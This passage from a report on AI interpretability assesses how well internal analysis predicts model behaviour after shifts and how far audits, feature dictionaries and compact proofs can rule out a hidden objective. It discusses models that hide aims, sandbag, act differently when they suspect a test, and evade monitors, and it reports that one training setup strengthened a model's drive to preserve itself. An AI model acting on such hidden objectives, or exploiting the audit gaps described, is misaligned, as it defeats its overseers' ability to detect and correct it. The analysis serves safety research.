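Examining internals helped most when no similar model had already shown its behaviour, which is the position of a developer with a new kind of model. On models held out from the analysis, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, but the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, reached 0.95. On models whose combination of settings had not appeared in the analysis, the settings fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the heads still reached 0.73.

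The test was repeated on 79 language models, each with about 19 million weights, that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows English grammar moves "does" to the front, while a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The presence of a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule with 76 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall. Since 59 of the 79 models had such a head, these figures imply that about two-thirds of all the models followed the rule. A model with the head was therefore only about nine percentage points more likely to follow the rule than a model picked at random from the 79.

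The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues made every head in the parentheses models attend equally to all positions. Models with the most common type of hierarchical head then followed the nesting rule more often, so those heads had made them follow it less often. Disabling the corresponding heads in the question models changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that a forecast can be useful even if the feature behind it is only a sign of the model's method, much as geneticists make predictions from correlations between inherited traits.

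Relying on traces requires first establishing that they correlate with behaviour. Li and colleagues could do this because they had hundreds of models whose behaviour on the new strings they could check. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a commercial model whose behaviour in the most important situations is known.

Other researchers predict behaviour from the consistency of a model's internal processing. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures whether a model uses the same circuit across different parts of a task, and finds that this predicts how well it performs on longer or differently structured problems. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proposes a similar test for classifiers, which counts a classifier as robust between two domains if its circuits for the same class stay similar and its circuits for different classes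 stay distinct.

### How further training will change a model's conduct

Developers also want to know how a model will behave after training that they have not yet carried out. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to forecast this from activations. The method starts from a trait that somebody has named, such as flattery:

1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
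2. Average the activations over the answers that show the trait, do the same for those that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. The result v is the persona vector.
3. Take a proposed set of training data, and have the model write its own answer to each prompt in it.
4. Compare the activations for the two sets of answers along v.

The forecast is

score = average of (h_data − h_own) · v/‖v‖

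where h_data is the activation for an answer in the training data and h_own is the activation for the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the training answers average 2.5 along v and the model's own answers average 0.5, the score is 2, and the developer should expect more flattery after training. A score near zero predicts little change. The researchers found that training sets with higher scores did tend to produce larger shifts in the trait.

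Adding the vector to the activations during training also helped prevent the shift. The vector already pushes the model towards flattery, so training on flattering data changes the weights less. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model shows less of the trait than it would if trained without the vector.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies similar directions to a model during training. For each trait, the procedure combines 30 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, which gives 150 activations of each kind. It then runs every saved version of the model on 115 neutral prompts, averages the activations, and measures how far the average has moved along each trait's direction. This resembles the early warning from GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature became more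 active before behavioural tests showed any misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) sets up a more detailed prediction of how well the model will score on each test question after narrow training. The prediction uses the activations that the model computes before this training, when given only the question.

All these methods test only for traits or failures that somebody has named, and most of the experiments use narrow training. Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in activations, so the effects of ordinary training on varied data may be harder to predict.

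Any forecast from a model's internals also has to be compared with one made by reading the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a set of 1,000 examples would make a particular model worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive. An AI agent reads the examples and rates how coherently they push a model towards that failure and how broadly they push it towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model was to it beforehand. On the five strongest models, which the researchers had excluded from the fitting, the forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.801. Leading language models given a plain description of the case reached only 0.48 to 0.65.

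The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and it was unclear whether the benefit carried over to open conversations. They describe another group's method that adds average representations of the training data to the original model, but they could not compute these for the proprietary models that made up much of their test set. Their results therefore set a standard for white-box forecasts but do not show whether any white-box method meets it.

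Behaviour on untested inputs is often hard to forecast. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Doing the same training on a different model gave the best forecast of these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35 when it predicted the changes from descriptions of the tests, and the models' predictions about themselves reached 0.24. Some side effects were alarming. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience strengthened its drive to preserve itself.

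### From a known mechanism to a prediction

People who cite an explanation of a model as grounds for trusting it elsewhere usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. On the inputs that researchers examined, mechanism M produces the behaviour.
2. On a new input, the parts of M do the same job.
3. No other mechanism takes over on the new input.
4. The researchers' description of M is exact enough to give its output there.
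5. The model will therefore do on the new input what M implies.

Support for premise 1 often comes from a circuit's faithfulness score, which can favour the wrong account and depends on how researchers disrupt the rest of the model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits found by automatic methods. The circuit with the better score had worse results on held-out data in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. In another set of tasks, one method's error rate rose from 8.4 to 51.9 per cent when researchers replaced the disrupted activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs.

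Two accounts of a model's behaviour can also fit the familiar data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that might choose gendered words by representing gender directly or by using a person's profession as a substitute. Other researchers could reproduce the evidence for either account. Only testing the model on unfamiliar sentences where the accounts predict different translations could show which is right.

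Disabling a component is another common check on premise 1, but models can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation in models of many sizes and families. A researcher who disables a component and sees little change may therefore wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

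*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that a backup switches on when the main parts of a model are removed. The paper studies a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, and identifies seven attention heads that already oppose the main heads in the intact model. Removing the main heads changes the strength of this opposition. Under either explanation, it is hard to measure a part's contribution by deleting it. Neither explanation shows that an unusual input would make other heads compensate, because the researchers changed the model in ways that never happen in normal use.

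Li and colleagues' models provide a direct test of premises 2 and 3. On the new strings, a quarter of the heads of the most common hierarchical type favoured the opposite positions from those implied by their pattern on familiar strings, so these heads were still present but no longer did the same job.

Premise 3 fails even more clearly. Among 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol. They could not have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have accepted many that they correctly rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. An investigator who correctly explained how one of these models handled familiar strings would therefore have predicted the wrong rule for the new ones. Nobody planted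 the rule, so conditional mechanisms like this can arise without the deliberate training that produces a backdoor.

Tests on familiar inputs would not have revealed the problem. Making attention uniform throughout the parentheses models lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects correlated at only 0.24 across models. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere.

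Researchers can check whether a mechanism transfers if they have examples from both settings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* finds a circuit on one version of a task and measures its faithfulness on another. It counts the transfer as a failure only if the circuit is less faithful there than one found on the second version, by more than sampling noise could explain. On one version of a task about coloured boxes, this noise could make repeated estimates differ by about 122 percentage points. The formula for faithfulness divides by the difference in score between the full model and one with every component disrupted, and here the two scores were almost the same.

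Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested premise 4 in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer models to choose the right closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, and then simplified the representations that one attention layer compares. On familiar bracket structures, simplified copies that kept as few as four directions made almost the same predictions as the originals. On unfamiliar structures, the originals remained nearly perfect, but the simplified copies made errors much more often, probably because the simplification kept the strongest patterns and the models needed weaker ones to handle new structures.

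Another simplification, which made the attention layer read from a single position, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified copy matched the original model on everything except strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was only about 75 per cent accurate, and the copy did slightly better. A safety case that relied on the copy would have underestimated the model's failures.

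The problem also appeared in larger models that predicted computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these on Java and simplified one head at a time. In the worst case, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61 per cent in programming languages it had not seen. Attribution graphs also depend on a simplified copy of the model, so they too may be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

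Prediction from mechanisms is still possible. Huang and colleagues succeeded because they checked on each input whether the mechanism still produced a usable result, instead of assuming that it would stay active. This approach is safer, but forecasts can't be made until the input is available.

Every premise of a prediction is less reliable when the situation changes, because the model may have learned something that only matters when it has real power or believes nobody is watching. Anthropic indirectly attempted such a prediction when it suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how the model would act if it did not suspect a test. But the scenarios were still invented, so the estimate could not be checked against a real outcome.

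### Verdict

The grade for predicting behaviour after a shift in inputs is "partly met". Counterfactual simulation predicted correct answers on altered questions in an open commercial model, but only after the model had received each question and only for tasks whose mechanism was partly known. Li and colleagues predicted a general rule in advance, though in small models on artificial tasks.

Internals improved predictions of single answers and general rules. Counterfactual simulation predicted better than the model's own confidence on most of the altered questions, and hierarchical heads predicted better than training settings for unfamiliar kinds of model. It is unknown whether internals also improve predictions of how behaviour changes after further training. Chen and colleagues forecast these changes with an AUROC of 0.801 without using internals, by combining a reading of the training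 data with the failure's usual frequency and the model's earlier answers. They did not compare these forecasts with forecasts from internals on the same cases.

The grade does not cover changes in the model's situation. The tests with a checkable outcome changed the input text or the training data, but not the model's power or oversight. A safety case therefore can't cite them as evidence of how a model will act once it has real power and no supervision.

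## Ruling out a hidden objective

No method can yet predict how a model will act with real power and no supervision, so a developer might instead try to show that the model has no hidden objective that would make such a situation dangerous, including one it pursues only in certain circumstances. A safety case must explain why the probability of such an objective is low enough for the decision at hand, but it need not prove that the objective is absent.

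### What a clean audit is worth

Developers usually approach this claim by searching for a hidden objective and reporting that they found none. How much this should reassure anyone depends on the audit's detection power, the share of models with a hidden objective that it would expose. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a model has such an objective even though the audit found nothing:

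P = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Here π is the probability before the audit, d is the detection power, and f is the share of harmless models that the audit wrongly accuses.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, so π is 10 per cent, and that the audit never flags a harmless model. If its detection power is 50 per cent, it clears 50 of the 100 along with all 900 harmless models, so 5.3 per cent of the 950 cleared models have a hidden objective. If its power is 15 per cent, it clears 85 of the 100, and the share is 8.6 per cent (85 of 985), only slightly below the original 10 per cent. False positives weaken the evidence from a clean result because fewer harmless models pass. If the audit wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless models, the two shares would rise to 5.8 and 9.5 per cent. With no false positives, reducing the share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent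 takes a detection power of about 91 per cent.

The starting probability is a matter of judgement. Early in 2024, Evan Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that training AI systems to pursue long-term results in the world would cause catastrophic problems, because such training might select for agents with aims of their own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is adapted from a document he wrote for his colleagues at Anthropic. His estimate was for a kind of training, not for one model, but someone who started from 25 per cent for a particular model would still be at 22 per cent after a clean audit with 15 per cent power.

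Repeating an audit helps less if every run misses the same hidden objectives. Ten clean, independent audits with 15 per cent power each would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 2.1 per cent. If the method can never find half of all hidden objectives and finds each of the others 30 per cent of the time, its average power is still 15 per cent, but ten clean audits lower the probability only to 5.4 per cent. Further repetitions cannot bring it below about 5.3 per cent.

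Nobody has measured detection power for objectives that arose by accident, so the nearest available numbers are win rates from auditing games. The 15 per cent in the example is the top of the range for agents that had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no training data. Win rates may understate detection power for real models, where good grounds for suspicion could be enough to delay a release even if the auditor can't name the objective. They may also overstate it, because researchers chose which objectives to plant and sometimes scored the guesses generously. Most games can't be used to estimate f, because they include no harmless models.

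An audit can also lose detection power if a developer retrains a model until the audit stops finding problems, because the training may remove the signs the audit looks for and leave the objective in place. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar point about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, where it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control.

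### What a dictionary leaves unexplained

No sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists every concept a model uses, so an auditor cannot replace a search for dangerous aims with a complete list and confirm that it contains none. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the Claude NLAs account for 60 to 80 per cent.

The variance a dictionary leaves unexplained could include a hidden objective. Suppose a model represents its hidden aim as one direction that is active on one token in a thousand, and that its magnitude on those tokens equals the typical distance of an activation from the mean. That direction would make up about 0.1 per cent of the total variance. A dictionary that explained 99 per cent of the variance could miss ten such directions, and one that explained 65 per cent could miss 350. SAE training also puts little pressure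 on the dictionary to learn a rare direction, because leaving it out adds almost nothing to the average error.

Researchers can't simply set a target for the reconstruction error. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction scores, but says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is unclear how to interpret those scores. Perfect reconstruction seems highly unrealistic, and the team does not know how small the error must be or how to tell from a given error what the tool can do. Losing a small part of an activation can matter a good deal, as the team found when it ran its probes for harmful requests on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original.

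Even a perfect dictionary would cover only the inputs researchers ran it on. A sabotage feature might exist but never activate in testing because no test gave the model an opportunity for sabotage. An auditor could search the dictionary for the feature without waiting for it to activate, but would then depend on its label, which can mislead, as one label did in the open reward-model organism.

### Guarantees from a known mechanism

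Some researchers make worst-case assumptions about the parts of a model they can't explain. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a model's internals to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

Running a model on every input would give such a guarantee without understanding how it works. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so checking them all is impossible. Knowing how the model works makes it possible to check far fewer cases and prove that the guarantee holds for the rest. A proof of this kind is called "compact".

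Gross and colleagues trained 151 models to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the results with the proofs.

The weights showed a simple method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 11, 3, the 12 receives about 73 per cent of the attention, the 11 receives 21 per cent, the 10 receives 6 per cent and the 3 almost none, so the model answers 12. The order of the numbers makes hardly any difference. In outline, one of the proofs uses these facts as follows:

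1. Split the model's calculation into the part that decides where to attend, the part that copies, and a direct path from the last number to the answer.
2. Check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of this kind, and they settle the longer list of sequences made from the same numbers.
3. For everything the explanation leaves out, such as the small effect of position, assume the value that would hurt the model most.
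4. Count the sequences on which the model must still be right. Their share of all sequences is the guaranteed accuracy.

The researchers built 102 proof strategies that use more or less of the explanation. The table gives the average results for five of them.

| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
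| The proof outlined above | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that relies on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A proof that also simplifies the attention and direct paths | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplifications, with a cruder limit on the unexplained parts | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time whichever proof the researchers used, so the lower figures reflect the limits of the proofs. Gross and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to what they call structureless errors, small parts of the weights that look like noise and have no explanation. A proof has to cover the case where all these errors push in the worst direction at once. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and each of 20 components could shift the lead by up to half a point. Random errors would typically add up to about 2 points and leave the answer unchanged,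 but the worst case is 10 points, so the proof cannot guarantee the right answer. A large model has many more than 20 components.

The guarantee also strictly tests an explanation, wherever it came from. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to small networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock face. The proof uses an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of elements, it computes how far the right answer leads in the copy and how much the real network could differ from the copy. If the lead is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right. In one example, the paper's explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 100 per cent, and a rival explanation of the same network gave 0 per cent. The paper's explanation gave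 a useful guarantee for a majority of the trained networks, but not all.

Scaling up has been slow, partly because researchers have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a dictionary like an SAE, but its features here span all the layers of one model instead of a single layer. Better automation would make the proofs easier to write but would not remove the noise.

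The largest model this kind of verification has reached is about the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used a solver, a program that checks logical statements exhaustively, to verify a circuit that picks the right closing quotation mark. The circuit consists of an early MLP and one later attention head, and a short program replaces the head's learned attention calculation. The check took 67 seconds and succeeded on all 1,280 cases. The guarantee covers only this modified circuit on these cases, not the rest of the model, and anyone could run a model of that size on 1,280 inputs directly.

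Even a compact proof for a commercial model would not necessarily rule out a hidden objective. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can cover any property that can be stated formally, but "has no dangerous objective" is harder to state formally than "names the largest number". A developer might substitute a narrower property, such as never sending data to an outside server, but a model could have harmful aims without violating it. A bound on average accuracy is also the wrong kind of guarantee for rare behaviour. The guarantee of 95.3 per cent still allows errors on about 790,000 sequences, and a model that waits for a particular opportunity might misbehave on far fewer.

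### The dispute over full understanding

Interpretability researchers are divided over whether to keep aiming for this kind of assurance, and this is one of their main disagreements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for ambition in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argues that people can discover a jailbreak only by stumbling on one that works, but that looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour.

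Meeting the target would matter a great deal, but it would not rule out a hidden objective. If "most problems" meant a detection power of 60 per cent, a clean audit would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent, or to 1.1 per cent if the power were 90 per cent. A year before the deadline, nobody has measured the detection power of audits for hidden objectives that arise by accident.

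Hubinger also argues that reading internals should hold up better than testing. More capable models will probably get better at behaving well when tested, but it isn't clear that they will get better at not *thinking* about doing so. Overseeing behaviour should therefore get harder as models improve, while he sees no fundamental reason that overseeing thinking should. He notes that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their reasoning and misbehaved in staged scenarios, so catching them is little evidence that we could catch a model that hides its aims well.

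This is a good argument for investing in the tools, but it concerns what is possible in principle. In practice, NLAs miss even some thoughts that a model has written down. A model may also do harm without having a thought that a monitor could catch, as the models trained to sandbag could.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but is worth having as one of several layers of defence. In the podcast interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that models had proved too messy for researchers to give the "robust guarantees" that some people hope for. The example from Bayes' rule shows how much an extra layer might add. A clean result from a black-box audit with 50 per cent power would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent. A clean result from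 a second, interpretability audit with 15 per cent power would lower it further, to 4.5 per cent if the two audits failed independently, or to 3.7 per cent if the second caught only models that the first missed. The gain is larger when the layers fail in different cases, so even a weak method can be useful.

Nanda's team announced its turn to "pragmatic" research in December 2025, partly explaining it through its own experience with SAEs, which it had pursued as a possible route to a readable version of any activation. In the six months after Anthropic's first SAE results, the team learned little about whether this would work, because it was measuring reconstruction quality. It learned much more from tasks with a checkable outcome, such as testing whether probes on SAE features would hold up on unfamiliar requests. The team therefore recommends that researchers choose tasks whose success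 would change their minds about the larger goal. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to the team, but it doesn't claim that such work is useless or should stop.

Critics replied that measurable tasks steer researchers away from understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that judging it against less demanding black-box methods preserves only the work that beats them, whether or not it explains anything. The post considers NLAs a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and because the describing model can invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having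 to supply one before developing their theories. Of those who disagreed, one answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and another, a longtime sceptic of reverse-engineering, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

The critics are right that the pragmatic programme, as its proponents describe it, does not lead to proof that a model has no hidden objective. Its measurable tasks include finding planted flaws, and success at those improves detection without closing the coverage gap. But the record of compact proofs supports the pragmatists' estimate of how far away such a proof is. Two years after a proof about models with 8,300 weights, researchers had verified one small circuit in a model of GPT-2's size. The two camps mostly agree about what the tools can now do towards this goal, but disagree about whether further work could change that.

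Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from the goal of full understanding, and it explained its new direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Two priorities are monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. This work serves Amodei's aim of detecting problems, but it would not show that a model has none. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

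### What developers rely on instead

Companies still have to decide whether to use models when they cannot rule out hidden objectives. In its second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's summary on a cybersecurity blog. The models reviewed included Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model.

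The claim closest to this goal is that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour and which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments, each with its own rating:

- Experience with earlier Claude models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
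- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Together, the four can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone only if they don't share a weakness. If each independently halved the odds of a hidden objective, they would lower a 10 per cent probability to 0.7 per cent. If they all failed for the same models, they would lower it only to 5.3 per cent. At least two seem to share a weakness, since an objective that escaped the assessment of the current models could have escaped the assessments of earlier ones too. The conclusion matters a lot because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in this way.

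None of these claims rests on interpretability alone. An earlier report by Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability investigations among several reasons to think a model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The others included the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with model organisms. Interpretability was therefore supporting evidence, and the experiments on finding hidden objectives would justify giving it about that much weight.

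The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

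A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities does not require ruling out a hidden objective, but it stops holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from models automating AI research was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for it.

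Investigators sometimes cannot examine a model's internals. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access to it. Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had examined its internals, though he accepts that current tools struggle with long episodes involving many agents. To use internal evidence in a future case, a developer would at least have to keep the model or record its activations.

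### Verdict

The grade for ruling out a hidden objective is "not met". Audits can lower the estimated probability of one, but nobody has measured how often they detect objectives that arose by accident. The feature dictionaries that might serve as an inventory of what a model represents leave a substantial part of its activations unexplained. Compact proofs give guarantees, but so far only about the accuracy of tiny models and about single circuits in a model of GPT-2's size. Nobody has stated the absence of a dangerous objective in a form that could be proved.

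Examining a model's internals could in principle add the most to this safety goal, because a proof about them can cover every input and testing can't. In practice, nobody has shown that it helps rule out a hidden objective in a commercial model. If a safety case states the detection power it assumes for an audit and why, it can cite a clean result as modestly lowering the probability of a hidden objective, but not as showing that none exists.
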